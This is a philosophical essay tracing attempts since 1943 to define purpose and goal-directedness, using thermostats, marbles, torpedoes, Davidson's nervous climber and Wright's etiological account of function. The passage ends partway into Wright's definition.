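Behaviour is active if the thing itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as it does for a thrown stone or a soaring bird. Active behaviour is either purposeful or random. Purposeful behaviour does not always use feedback from the goal. For example, a snake strikes at a frog too fast for its eyes to correct the movement. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" reserves the word "teleological" for purposeful behaviour that feedback controls. Some teleological behaviour is also predictive. A cat runs towards the place where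 the mouse is about to be, while an amoeba only follows whatever it is reacting to. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes a higher order of prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone.

The snake example doesn't fit very well with another sentence in the paper, that "all purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back". Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feed-back" loosely. On this reading, every purposeful act needs a signal from the goal to start it, but only some acts keep receiving signals along the way. This makes the paper consistent, although a single signal that starts a movement isn't feedback in any ordinary sense, since it returns no information about the movement.

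"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" denied that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel so that it won't favour any result. A clock has a purpose for its owner, but its movement doesn't work towards a final condition. Someone can use a gun to hit a target, but can also fire it at random, so reaching a target is no part of how the gun itself works. A torpedo that steers towards a ship is different, because its movements depend on where the ship is. By this reasoning the planet is like the clock, because it keeps going round and no point on its orbit is a final condition.

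### Behaviour that "may be interpreted" as purposeful

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". It defines a goal as the state in which such behaviour ends, once the object has come into a "definite correlation" with something else, which may be a thing or an event, and the correlation may be one of place or of timing.

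The words "may be interpreted" are a problem because people can interpret almost anything, even a marble, as directed to a goal. If any interpretation counts, the definition is trivial. If only correct interpretations count, we need to know what makes one correct, and answering "the behaviour really is directed to a goal" would make the definition circular. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that the definition is vague enough to be "operationally largely meaningless", but treats the concept of purpose as too useful to give up.

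"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) bases the concept of purpose on voluntary action. Someone who drinks from a glass decides to bring it to her mouth, but doesn't decide which muscles to contract or in what order. The paper calls this purpose a physiological fact, not a matter of interpretation. That seems right, and it gives the theory at least one clear case. But she knows her purpose because she has it in mind. A torpedo has nothing in mind, so calling both purposeful depends on finding some other feature they share.

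Feedback is the obvious candidate for defining purpose without circularity. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines teleological behaviour as behaviour controlled by its error, meaning the difference between a thing's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". This definition again relies on interpretation. Measuring the error requires knowing the target, and if the target is whatever the behaviour is for, the definition still presupposes purpose.

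We could instead accept that goals depend on what interests observers. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992) gives three objections. Nothing would have had a goal before there were people, organisms that nobody ever discovers would have none, and someone can care a great deal whether a marble returns to the bottom of its bowl without giving it a goal. A defender could answer the first two by saying that a system has a goal if observers *would* take an interest in it. The marble objection is harder to answer, because the observer is present and interested, and the marble still has no goal.

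### Taylor's stopped clock and the pursuing car

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper on almost every point. He noted that its definition of behaviour would cover a motionless object with other things moving around it. He also noted that the paper never explained what it meant by "correlation", although its definition of a goal relied on the term.

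His most damaging examples, which Nahas describes, were machines that had gone wrong. A roulette wheel with a weight in it comes to rest in the same place every time. If a clock breaks down at midnight on 1 January, its hands have reached a definite correlation with the New Year. Under the definition, both machines acquired a purpose when they went wrong.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950) replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor objected to almost everything in their earlier paper. They conceded his point about the roulette wheel. Nahas reports that they revised their classification to include behaviour that is passive but purposeful, such as that of the weighted wheel and a compass needle.

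This concession undermines the 1943 classification's reason for excluding the marble, which was that the marble is passive, since all its energy comes from whoever pushed it up the side of the bowl. If passive things can have purposes, and a compass needle swinging back to north is one of them, it is hard to see why a marble rolling back to the bottom isn't another. Having its own supply of energy was never a good test of whether something has a purpose anyway. The sun has its own supply, and if fusion in its core speeds up, the core expands and cools, which slows the fusion down again. The sun is therefore an active system with negative feedback, but hardly anyone thinks it is aiming at a temperature.

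Their other argument was better. They imagined a car following a man along a road "with the clear purpose of running him down", in a passage that *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes. They asked what important difference it would make to our analysis of the car's behaviour if the driver were a machine with suitable sensors and controls instead of a human being. The man would have the same reason to run in either case. Rosenblueth and Wiener insisted that we should be able to recognise a purpose from the act, without examining or speculating about the structure of whatever performs it.

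But a cart that the man pulls on a rope would also follow him round every bend. To tell it from the car, we could have him walk round a lamp post. The car would steer clear of the post and keep following him, while the cart would get stuck. So even if a purpose shows in behaviour, watching one drive may not reveal it, because we also need to know what the thing would have done in other conditions. Some differences in purpose may also not show until very late. A driver who only wants to frighten the man behaves exactly like one who wants to kill him until it is time to brake.

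Testing other conditions also rules out Taylor's clock. If the clock is repaired and its hands are set to three o'clock, it will not stop at midnight again. The marble is harder to rule out because it comes back every time.

### A heater and a marble with the same equation

Consider a heater whose output varies smoothly, which is easier to analyse than one that switches on and off. Let T be the temperature of the room and T₀ the temperature outside. The room loses heat in proportion to the difference between them, and the heater warms it at a rate h, so

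dT/dt = −a(T − T₀) + h,

where a is larger for a draughtier house. The controller sets

h = a(20 − T₀) + b(20 − T).

The term a(20 − T₀) is the heat needed to hold the room at 20 °C in the usual weather. The term b(20 − T) is the feedback, which adds heat when the room is too cold and takes some away when it is too warm. As long as the heater is neither fully off nor at full power, combining the two equations gives

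dT/dt = −k(T − 20), with k = a + b.

Now put a marble in a bowl of thick oil, at a small distance x from the bottom. The slope pushes it back with a force proportional to x, and in thick oil its speed is proportional to the force, so

dx/dt = −kx,

where k now depends on the marble's weight, the curve of the bowl and the thickness of the oil. If we write x for T − 20, the heater's equation turns into the marble's, and both have the solution

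x(t) = x(0) e^(−kt).

If k is 2 per hour, a room that starts 4 degrees too cold will be 2 degrees too cold after 21 minutes. A marble that starts 4 millimetres from the bottom, in oil thick enough to give it the same k, will be 2 millimetres away after 21 minutes.

They also respond alike to a steady disturbance. Suppose that a is 0.2 per hour and b is 1.8, and that the weather turns 10 degrees colder than the controller allows for. The room then settles at 19 °C, just as a steady sideways push holds the marble a little off centre. Engineers can remove the heater's shortfall by making it add up its past errors, which means including another term in h, c∫(20 − T) dt. Differentiating the new equation for x = T − 20, with the weather steady, gives

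d²x/dt² + k dx/dt + cx = 0.

This is the equation of a marble in thinner oil, where it can roll past the bottom and back. The improved heater reaches 20 °C despite the cold, while a marble under a steady push does not return to the bottom. But if the oil flows past the marble for a while and then stops, the marble also returns exactly to the bottom, and the oil's flow enters the marble's equation in the same way as a change in the weather enters the heater's.

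So a definition that refers only to how x changes has to give both systems a goal or neither. Defining negative feedback purely by causes and effects doesn't distinguish them either. When the room warms, the heater's output falls, which cools the room. When the marble moves right, the force to the left grows, which moves it left. The systems do differ in that nothing in the bowl measures an error, but anyone who relies on this difference has to say what measuring is without mentioning a purpose. They also have to examine the system's internal workings, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had deliberately avoided.

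Delay is a more promising difference. A real heater responds to the temperature as it was some time d ago, so

dT/dt = −k(T(t − d) − 20).

A correction that arrives late enough pushes the wrong way, and once kd exceeds π/2 the swings grow instead of dying down. If k is 2 per hour, this happens when the delay exceeds 47 minutes. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw a resemblance between these swings and the movements of patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. The researchers inferred that the cerebellum's main function is to control the feedback in purposeful movement, a hypothesis that physiologists could test. The slope of a bowl acts on a marble without delay, but delay can't be what gives a heater its goal, because engineers improve heaters by shortening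 it.

### Persistence and directive correlation

The philosophers who took up the subject in the 1950s accepted that goal-directed behaviour was ordinary physics, and looked for a condition that would exclude the marble. The British philosopher R. B. Braithwaite proposed "persistence toward the goal under varying conditions", as Beckner quotes him. This condition includes the thermostat and excludes the stopped clock and the planet, which doesn't return to its old orbit after a collision, but it still includes the marble.

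Requiring more persistence makes the problem worse, because a marble in a deep bowl is more persistent than a small heater in a draughty house. The marble recovers from any push that leaves it inside the rim, but the heater can't keep the house warm on a really cold night.

Others also required learning. The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that a purposive animal must get better at reaching its goal over successive trials. Perry had discussed thermostats in *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation* (1917), long before cybernetics, and Nahas explains why Perry doubted that they have purposes. A thermostat's response restores the temperature, but Perry saw no reason to say that it occurs *in order to* restore it. When an animal tries one movement after another and keeps the one that works, it makes sense to call that movement a means to an end. Requiring learning would exclude the marble, but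 Beckner objects that any ability an animal can learn could in principle be innate. A bird that builds a perfect nest at the first attempt would have no purpose in building it, while a clumsier bird that improved with practice would. We also can't say that an animal gets "better" or that a movement "works" unless we already know what the animal is after.

George Sommerhoff tried to describe the organisation that lies behind persistence. In his *Analytical Biology* (1950), he called it directive correlation, and Beckner illustrates it with a machine that keeps pointing at a moving target. The target's position and the machine's direction are directively correlated if they meet three conditions:

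- They are independent, in that any value of one is compatible with any value of the other. The machine can point anywhere, wherever the target is.
- An earlier value of some steering variable helps to cause both of them. In this case the steering variable is the target's own earlier position.
- The values that result are enough to bring about the goal state, in which the machine points at the target.

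Sommerhoff counted behaviour as purposive if the steering variable was itself one of the two correlated variables, as it is here.

The thermostat passes, at least approximately. The variables are the weather and the heater's output. The heater could give out any amount of heat in any weather, earlier weather affects both variables, and together they keep the room near 20 °C. The marble seems to fail, because in a given bowl its position determines the force on it. Beckner excludes rivers for a similar reason, since a river's direction isn't independent of the terrain. The planet fails too, because under the law of gravity its acceleration can only point at its star, even though this looks rather like tracking a target.

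This is a clear improvement on persistence, and Beckner calls the approach "undoubtedly correct". But it also fits things that have no purpose, such as a strip of torn plastic that has caught on a fence and streams out downwind. The strip's direction and the wind's are independent in Sommerhoff's sense, because at a given moment the strip could be lying at any angle to the wind. The wind a moment ago helped to cause both the present wind and the present angle of the strip, so the strip points downwind and swings round when the wind changes. It therefore meets every condition that the tracking machine meets.

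### Nagel's independent variables

The American philosopher Ernest Nagel stated the requirement of independence more generally. His main example was the water content of a mammal's blood, which stays at about 90 per cent. When the animal drinks or sweats, its kidneys change how fast they remove water from the blood, and its muscles change how fast they release water into it. Nagel recognised that almost anything that settles into equilibrium is persistent, and that the term "goal-directed" would distinguish very little if it applied to all such things. He therefore required that, within limits, the value of each controlling variable at a given moment be compatible with any value of the others.

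He didn't make it entirely clear which variables he meant. Bedau goes through the possibilities, and finds a pendulum for nearly all of them.

A rule that at least two independent variables must affect the system excludes a marble or a simple pendulum, but it admits a pendulum hanging from a rubber band, because the length of the band changes with the temperature. The rule could instead require two independent *restoring* forces, but then a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath would qualify, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob back. Requiring these forces to work in coordination excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes Nagel's own example. The kidneys and the muscles each respond to the concentration of water in the blood, but they don't respond to each other, just as gravity doesn't respond to the magnet. And requiring the restoring forces to be independent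 of the disturbances excludes the thermostat, because a working thermostat's output depends on the disturbance.

Nagel later answered, in 1977, that the restoring forces may depend on the disturbances, provided that the system itself creates this dependence and the laws of nature alone do not. He illustrated this with the governor that James Watt invented for the steam engine in 1788. Two metal balls spin round a shaft driven by the engine. If the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. If the governor is disconnected, any engine speed is compatible with any position of the balls, so the dependence comes from the system. Nagel's condition also gives the right answer about the thermostat, since someone can disconnect the bending strip from the heater. The condition doesn't apply to the planet, because the planet has no state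 to which it returns.

Bedau objects that one can also smash the bowl. The marble will then no longer return, so its return depended on how the system was arranged as well as on gravity. A defender of Nagel might answer that unhitching the governor removes only the link between the engine and the spinning balls, which can both still work, whereas smashing the bowl removes the restoring force itself. Bedau's objection survives this reply, because we can replace the bowl with a tilted tray instead of smashing it. The slope still pushes on the marble, but the push no longer depends on where the marble is, just as a heater that is stuck on gives out heat whatever the temperature. The shape of the bowl is therefore the link between position and force.

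Robert Van Gulick suggested in 1980 that for a system to have a goal, the connection between disturbance and correction must not be simple and direct. Bedau responds with a pendulum that has a steel bob on a rubber band. It hangs from another pendulum and swings over an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall, and the temperature of the rubber band depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge. The connection is hard to call simple or direct, but this pendulum has no more of a goal than the one he started with.

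These examples are convincing about pendulums, and they show that adding parts to a system doesn't give it a goal. They don't prove that every condition on a system's organisation must fail. But each proposal either counted something inert as purposeful or excluded a mammal, and by 1992 philosophers had been making such proposals for almost fifty years.

### Missing goals and too many goals

In *Thoughts on Teleology* (1959), the American philosopher Israel Scheffler raised two further problems, which arise even for things that clearly do have goals.

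One difficulty with the 1943 definition is that the goal may not exist. The definition takes reaching a goal to mean reaching some correlation with another object, but alchemists searched for the philosopher's stone, and there was no such object. Perry had considered a more ordinary case, recounted by Nahas, in which someone hunts for a pin where there is none. He compared the search to a lock and finding a pin to a key that would fit the lock if the key existed, since finding a pin would complete the search if there were one to find.

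The best reply open to a theory based on behaviour is probably that having a goal depends on what a system would do in suitable conditions. A torpedo fired into an empty sea still has a goal, because it would turn towards a ship if one appeared. But it is hard to decide which conditions we may imagine. If we may change only the surroundings, a thermostat with a burnt-out heater has no goal, because it wouldn't warm the room in any weather. If we may also imagine repairs, we need to know what counts as a repair. Fitting a new heater seems allowed, unlike fitting the marble with a motor, but presumably because the thermostat is *supposed* to have a heater.

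A fault that shifts the target is a worse problem for a definition based on persistence. Suppose someone bends the strip, and the thermostat now holds the room at 23 °C. The room's temperature follows dT/dt = −k(T − 23) and returns to 23 °C after every disturbance. Judged by its persistence, the thermostat is working perfectly and its goal is 23 °C. We can say it has gone wrong only by appealing to the number on its dial, which a person put there.

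Scheffler's other problem is that a system may have too many goals. Whenever the thermostat brings the room to 20 °C, it also brings the strip to a certain curvature and burns some fuel, so the feedback theory must explain why the temperature is the goal. The best reply is to vary the conditions until one of these results changes while another stays the same. In colder weather the heater burns more fuel to keep the temperature the same, so burning a certain amount of fuel is not the goal. This reply succeeds for the thermostat, and it also helps distinguish the heart's pumping from its sound. The nerves make the heart beat faster if a person's blood pressure drops, but nothing in the body compensates if a doctor muffles the sound of the heart.

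But the same method can identify a goal that nobody intended. If someone puts a candle under the thermostat's strip, the heater will stay off while the room freezes. The thermostat is keeping the strip at 20 °C, so by this method its goal is the temperature of the strip. Similarly, Allied ships in the Second World War towed noise-makers to draw acoustic torpedoes away from their hulls, and a torpedo that chased a noise-maker was doing exactly what it did when it chased a ship. We say that the candle fooled the thermostat because people install thermostats to warm rooms. We can learn from feedback which variable a device controls, but not that it was supposed to control a different one.

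### Does value break the circle?

Bedau concludes that the marble's behavior lacks value, and that no amount of complexity would make up for that. Looking for grubs is good for a woodpecker, and a governor is good for the people who use the engine, but a marble reaching the bottom of a bowl need not benefit anything.

To test this, he leaves the marble and bowl as they are and adds someone who benefits. An imaginary animal might have an organ like a marble in a bowl that helps it keep its balance. A person might put a bowl and marble on a surface to find out how stable the surface is. The same equation still describes the marble's movement, but the marble now has a function, and its movement contributes to the goals of the animal or the person.

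A defender of feedback can reply that the difference lies in the animal's nerves and muscles, which respond to the organ. Bedau answers that belonging to a larger and more complicated system isn't enough, because a solar system full of planets, moons and comets could contain something like the marble and still have no goal. This is true, but nothing in such a solar system corrects its behaviour in response to the marble's position, as the animal does in response to the organ. A fairer test would keep all the connections and remove the benefit. If the last tenant moves out and leaves the heating on, the thermostat keeps an empty house at 20 °C and does nobody any good, but it would be odd to say that it lost its goal when the tenant left.

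Bedau partly allows for this. He offers value as a necessary but not sufficient condition, and adds in a note that the system need not actually be of value if an appropriate person believed or intended that it would be. That accounts for the thermostat, but it relies on the intentions of whoever installed it, which are already purposes.

Woodpeckers and plants have no installer, so their case depends on what Bedau means by "good for". He says something is good for a plant if it promotes the plant's own interests, and if those interests don't depend on how anyone else values the plant. Water is good for a plant in this sense. A steady flow of water also sustains the vortex in a draining bath, but he says it isn't good for the vortex, because a vortex has no interests.

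Most people would agree with him about the vortex, but saying why is much harder. Plants and vortices both last only while the right materials flow through them. Survival can't be in a plant's interest merely because the plant tends to survive, or the vortex would have an interest in surviving too. If the plant has interests because its parts have functions or because it aims to stay alive, we are explaining purpose by value and value by purpose. Appealing to the plant's health may lead to the same circle, since one natural answer to what makes a plant healthy is that its roots and leaves are doing what they are for. Pleasure and pain might break the circle, since someone could presumably explain why pain is bad for an animal without mentioning functions. But then only the woodpecker, and not the plant, would have interests.

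Bedau isn't much troubled by the charge of circularity. He says it arises only if we combine his account with a theory that explains a thing's good by its function, and there are other theories of value. Even with such a theory, the combination might not be circular, depending on the details. And if it were, the two theories could still be informative together, because people can understand purpose without noticing that it involves value.

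This last reply is reasonable if the question is how purpose and value are related. It is less helpful to someone who can't yet tell which things have purposes. She would first have to find out which things have interests, and separating plants from vortices on that basis is very nearly the problem she started with. So appealing to value mostly moves the circularity from purposes to interests, although purpose and value may well belong together.

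Not every purpose involves a benefit, either. The woman may be walking to the shop for cigarettes, knowing they are bad for her. Reaching the shop is still the purpose of her walk, because that is what she has in mind.

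## Human purposes as intentions, 1957 to 1976

The woman's purpose seems easier to explain than the thermostat's, because she has the shop in mind. Suppose she wants milk and believes she can get it by walking to the shop. She has this desire and belief before she leaves the house, and together they cause her to set off. If explaining her walk by its purpose just means explaining it by that desire and belief, the explanation doesn't depend on anything that hasn't happened yet.

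If she finds the shop shut, her desire for milk and her false belief that it was open still explain why she walked there. The two women who set out in the same state of mind were walking for the same reason, even though one woman's shop had burned down. Similarly, alchemists could want the philosopher's stone although it didn't exist. The purpose of the walk is to get milk, not to wear down her shoes, because milk is what she wanted.

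Most people who didn't know that purpose was a philosophical problem would probably say this about her, but turning it into a definition is much harder.

### Anscombe's question "Why?"

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which "a certain sense of the question 'Why?'" applies, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. She began with this question rather than with desires. If someone asks the woman why she is walking down a side street, she can say that she is going to the shop. If someone asks a man why he knocked a cup off the table, he may say that he was startled. This also answers a "why" question, but being startled wasn't his reason for doing anything.

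A chain of such questions can show how a person's purposes fit together. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, a man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is refilling the house's supply. These are three descriptions of one action. An action can be intentional under one description and not under another, as when Oedipus struck a man intentionally and struck his own father unintentionally with the same blow. Similarly, the woman's walk may set a dog barking behind a fence. If we asked why she was annoying the dog, she could say she didn't know she was, which Anscombe counted as refusing the question.

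It is difficult to say which sense of "Why?" is relevant. In her summary, Anscombe mentions the "danger of moving in a circle" when explaining what a reason for acting is. She tried to avoid the circle by first describing cases where the question doesn't apply. This is a good way to sort actions, but someone who couldn't already tell a reason like "to get some milk" from a cause like "I was startled" would still need help.

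O'Brien, in *Actions and questions*, admires the approach because it is social and doesn't start from mental states and causes. But people sometimes answer "Why?" falsely, so something other than the answer must determine their real reason.

### Reasons as causes

Suppose the woman's brother-in-law is due to visit and she would rather be out. She knows that walking to the shop will get her the milk and spare her the visit. She says she went for the milk. What would make this true?

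The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought it had to be a matter of what caused her to go. This view was unpopular when he defended it in 1963. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many philosophers at the time were convinced that reasons couldn't cause anything, and Davidson did more than anyone else to change their minds.

Davidson's paper, reprinted in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), defines a "primary reason" as a favourable attitude towards actions of a certain kind, together with a belief that this action is of that kind. Davidson pointed out that a person can have a reason for doing something and do it, but not for that reason. So "she went to the shop because she wanted milk" means more than "she went to the shop and she wanted milk". He argued that the "because" means that wanting milk caused her to go. It also follows that people can be wrong about their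 own reasons. A man who poisons Charles may want both to spare him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be mistaken about which of these desires made him do it.

Davidson admitted that part of his case was the lack of a good alternative. Carl Ginet later proposed one, that the woman's reason is whichever one she intends to act on as she walks, whether or not it caused her to walk. That may be true, but it can't be used to define intention because it assumes that she has an intention.

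One objection to Davidson was that causes must be logically distinct from their effects, and wanting to turn on a light seems logically tied to turning it on. He replied that the tie is only between the words. If A caused B, then "the cause of B caused B" is true by logic alone, but A still caused B. Another objection was that causes require laws, and there is no law that people who want milk walk to shops. Davidson agreed, but argued that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing a law that predicts which blows break which windows. If a hurricane reported on page 5 of Tuesday's newspaper caused a catastrophe reported on page 13 of Wednesday's, we wouldn't look for a law about events reported on those pages. The laws that connect reasons with actions may likewise use the terms of neurology or physics.

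These replies convincingly defend a claim about reasons, but they don't define purpose. Davidson's list of favourable attitudes includes "public and private goals and values", so his account assumes that we know what a goal is. In 1963 he still hoped that someone would complete the list of conditions for an intentional action, but by 1973 he had given up.

### The nervous climber

He changed his mind because of an example in which a climber is holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would rid him of both. This want and this belief so unnerve him that he loosens his hold. He had a reason to loosen it, the reason caused him to do so, and the result was exactly what he wanted, but he didn't do it intentionally.

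The obvious fix is to require that the desire and belief cause the movement *in the right way*. But if "the right way" just means the way desires cause movements when people act on purpose, the definition is circular. To avoid this, we need to describe the right way without referring to purpose.

Davidson discusses David Armstrong's suggestion that events must roughly follow the agent's plan. This helps with a case from Daniel Bennett, in which a gunman misses his target, but the shot panics some wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman planned to kill him with the bullet, so events did not follow the plan. The suggestion does not help with the climber, who had only one step to carry out, loosening his hold, and his hold did loosen. Whatever went wrong happened earlier, between the wanting and the movement of his hands.

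Alvin Goldman's theory puts another want in this gap. Perhaps the climber's wish to be rid of the weight must make him want to loosen his hold, and this second want must move his hands. But the second want could also loosen his hold by unnerving him. Paul Churchland proposed a law that people do what they believe is the best way to get what they want, provided they are able to and have no "overriding want". Davidson couldn't see how to show that a want was overriding except by the fact that the person acted on it. He also noted that someone might have the want and the belief and never put the two together.

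A more promising idea is that the movement must depend on *what* the agent wants. Brewer says that the climber's letting go doesn't depend on his reasons in the right way, because the fact that they are reasons for letting go plays no part in causing it. We can test for this dependence by supposing that the climber instead wants to lower his partner gently on to a ledge. If he is acting deliberately, his hands will let the rope out slowly, but if he is horrified by his own thoughts, they may slip just as before. The only purpose word this test uses is "wants", since we ask only what his hands would do if he wanted something else.

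But fright can also depend on what someone wants. A climber's hands might shake more the more weight he wants to be rid of, so that his grip always loosens by the right amount, and he still wouldn't be letting go on purpose. We could add that the movement must be open to correction. If the rope snags on his glove, a man who means to let go will shake it free, but one who has lost his nerve will not. This is the negative feedback of the 1940s, improved because the target is now what the climber wants and no observer has to supply it.

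But some deliberate movements, such as snapping one's fingers, are over before anyone could correct them. We would have to say that the person *would* have corrected the movement if there had been time. A correction must also come about in the right way. If the snagged rope frightens the climber so badly that his hand jerks free, he has corrected the movement only by luck. So these conditions exclude many accidents but don't fully explain what distinguishes an accident from an action.

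Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action, and concluded that nobody could define the freedom to act without appealing to intention. He still held that reasons are causes. The climber is a counterexample to a definition, and we don't need a definition to know that the woman is walking because she wants milk. The subtitle of *On deviant causal chains* is "no need for a general criterion". That may be right for someone judging a particular climber, but anyone seeking a definition needs a general criterion.

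### Behaviour that a goal requires

The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor wanted to explain purpose without starting from desires. In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), he claimed that purposive behaviour occurs because it is required for a goal.

Jonathan Bennett gives a version of this idea in *Cognitive ethology*. Let A be some behaviour and G some condition. An animal is "A/G" if, given its situation and how it is built, doing A soon would bring it to G shortly afterwards. G is the animal's goal if, for any A, the animal does A whenever it is A/G and physically able to do A. An animal whose goal is eating will kill when killing would lead to eating, and climb when climbing would. Being A/G is a fact about the animal now, so the future doesn't have to cause anything.

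This works well when the woman's usual street is closed, because turning left would then get her to the shop. But she turns left because she *thinks* it will get her there. If the shop had burned down overnight without her knowing, no turn would get her there, but she would still turn left. So the law has to mention her beliefs, and Bennett does expect a theory of belief and desire to fit inside a broader theory of goals.

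The marble is also a problem, because wherever it is on the side of the bowl, it rolls downhill, and rolling downhill is what would take it to the bottom. Andrew Woodfield made this objection using a free-swinging pendulum, according to Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira's 1983 review of his book.

In 1967 the physiologist Denis Noble raised a different objection, which he looks back on in *Kathy Wilkes, Teleology, and the Explanation of Behaviour* (2022). He argued that Taylor's position seemed to allow behaviour to differ without any difference at a lower level, such as the nerves, and he found this hard to accept. If he was right, then whenever the woman must do something different to reach the shop, something in her body or surroundings must be different too. We could then restate Taylor's law without the goal, by listing the physical states in which she turns left and those in which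 she turns right.

Taylor replied that there might be no physical gap, but the list might still have no pattern. Roadworks, a flooded underpass and a friend's warning on the telephone all send different signals through the woman's nerves, but they all make her usual street a bad way to get to the shop. The pattern would therefore appear only when we described her behaviour in terms of the goal.

Noble answered that in that case the dispute was conceptual, not empirical. This was a significant concession for Taylor, who had thought that evidence would decide between mechanistic and teleological explanations of behaviour. Noble seems to be right, because he and Taylor could agree about every nerve signal and every turn and still disagree about which description explained the walk.

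Taylor's reply does suggest a way to exclude the marble. The marble's positions and movements follow a simple equation, dx/dt = −kx, and mentioning a goal adds nothing to it. But the simple thermostat follows the same equation, so this test would exclude the thermostat too.

### Desires first, everything else by extension

Woodfield (1976) offered a single account of purposes, goals and functions in *Teleology*, and made the mind the core case. In an example that Quilici Gonzales and colleagues use, "Peter took an antibiotic in order to cure his flu" means that he took it because he wanted to cure his flu and believed that the antibiotic would help. (Antibiotics don't work on flu, but the analysis requires only that Peter thought they did.)

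Counterexamples led Woodfield to a fuller version. Peter's desire and belief must start and sustain a desire to take the antibiotic. That desire, together with a belief that the time is right, must then produce an inner state that controls his action. The climber presumably fails this condition because no such state controls his hands. But "controls" might mean correcting the movement by feedback, which leaves the problem of lucky corrections, or guiding the movement as the agent intends, which makes the account circular.

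Woodfield had also tried an account without inner states. On this account, an animal's goal is something that benefits it and that it reaches persistently by varying routes. He rejected the account because of an imaginary calf with a genetic defect that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. Sucking the tail is the calf's goal, though it does the calf no good. The example is also a problem for Bedau's later view that goals require value, unless the calf somehow believes the tail will do it good.

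Taken strictly, the analysis implies that plants, simple animals and all machines have no purposes. Woodfield therefore extended it to systems with inner states analogous to desires and beliefs. How close does the analogy have to be? A thermostat's dial setting is a little like a desire for 20 °C, and the bend in its metal strip is a little like a belief about how warm the room is. The "belief" can even be false, for example when someone puts a candle under the strip.

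Woodfield accepted that thermostats have no purposes of their own. He thought feedback explains how a system achieves a purpose, but not what it is to have one. A thermostat's function is to keep a room warm because someone built it to do that, and people wrongly project the builder's purpose on to the device. This accounts for the usual judgment about thermostats, but it leaves open which inner states are enough like desires for a system to have purposes. If we say that a state is like a desire when it makes a system pursue something, the definition is circular, because pursuing something already involves having a purpose.

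Davidson considered a definition of this kind, in which wanting to turn on a light means being ready to do whatever one believes will turn it on. He rejected it because desires also show in other ways, including feelings. Requiring feelings would exclude the thermostat, but probably the amoeba too. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues accept Woodfield's analysis of purposive behaviour, but complain that desire and belief may be as puzzling as the purposes they are meant to explain.

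The heart is harder still, because nothing in it resembles a desire to pump blood. *How the Concepts of Function and Structure Work* (1971) suggests that people borrowed talk of an organ's function from talk of machine parts, which somebody did design for a purpose. "The heart is for pumping" would then mean roughly that a designer would have wanted it for pumping. This could well be how people came to talk about hearts, but we would still need to know why the imaginary designer wanted the heart to pump blood rather than to make a sound.

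Woodfield's own answer was that an organ's functions are the things it does that promote the organism's good, such as its survival. His reviewers object that the sound of the heart also does people good, now that doctors listen to it. Woodfield's account of sentences such as "the heart beats in order to circulate the blood" offers a better answer. He takes them to mean that the heartbeat is there *because* circulating the blood does the organism good. The sound may help a doctor, but hearts didn't come to make it for that reason. This distinguishes the pumping from the sound, but it relies on how hearts came to be there, which no present desire can explain.

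### Why does she want the milk?

A woman is walking to the shop to buy milk for her tea. If we ask why she is walking, why she is going to the shop and why she wants milk, she can answer each question herself by giving a further purpose. But if we ask why she wants milk in her tea, she may say that she just likes it. Davidson allows "for no reason" as a proper answer here, meaning that she has no reason beyond wanting to.

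We can still ask why she likes it. Perhaps her parents gave it to her that way, in a country where most people drink tea with milk. Milk agrees with her because her body still makes plenty of lactase, the enzyme that breaks down the sugar in milk, while most of the world's adults make much less of it than they did as babies. Wolfram traces human goals in general to this kind of biological and cultural history. These answers are more like "because I was startled" than "to get some milk". They give causes rather than the woman's reasons for doing anything, so somewhere along the chain we have stopped asking Anscombe's "Why?"

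The woman's purpose in walking to the shop depends on her present desire and belief, and her past explains why she has that purpose. Suppose a second woman grew up hating milk in her tea and acquired the taste last month from a flatmate. She has a different history, but she is walking to the shop for the same purpose. Davidson also separated the question of what someone's purpose is from the question of how they came to have it. He thought that how people acquired their desires might matter to how free they are, but that it belonged to a different level of discussion.

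Every desire has a history, but that doesn't make purpose itself historical. The marble also has a history of how it got to the rim. Some philosophers think history affects the first question too, because a brain state can be about milk only if it has the right sort of past. They argue over Swampman, an imaginary physical duplicate of Davidson with no past. If these philosophers are wrong, we can say what the woman is doing, and what for, without knowing about her childhood.

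The enzyme lactase in her gut is for breaking down milk sugar, but it has no desires, and the woman may never have heard of it. So we can't explain its purpose by a present desire and leave the history for later.

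## Purpose defined by past effects, from 1973

The lactase in the woman's gut has no desires, but its history helps explain why it is there. Young mammals that made the enzyme got more nourishment from their mothers' milk than those that didn't, so they were more likely to survive and reproduce. She makes lactase today partly because it broke down milk sugar in her ancestors. In 1973 the American philosopher Larry Wright based a definition of function on explanations like this one.

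### Wright's two conditions

According to Wright's definition, which Tugby quotes, "the function of X is Z" means two things:

- (a) X is there because it does Z.
- (b) Z is a result of X's being there.

Animals have hearts because hearts pump blood, and the pumping happens because the hearts are there, so pumping meets both conditions. The thumping sound fails condition (a), since it isn't why animals have hearts. Holding up glasses also fails (a), since it isn't why people have noses.

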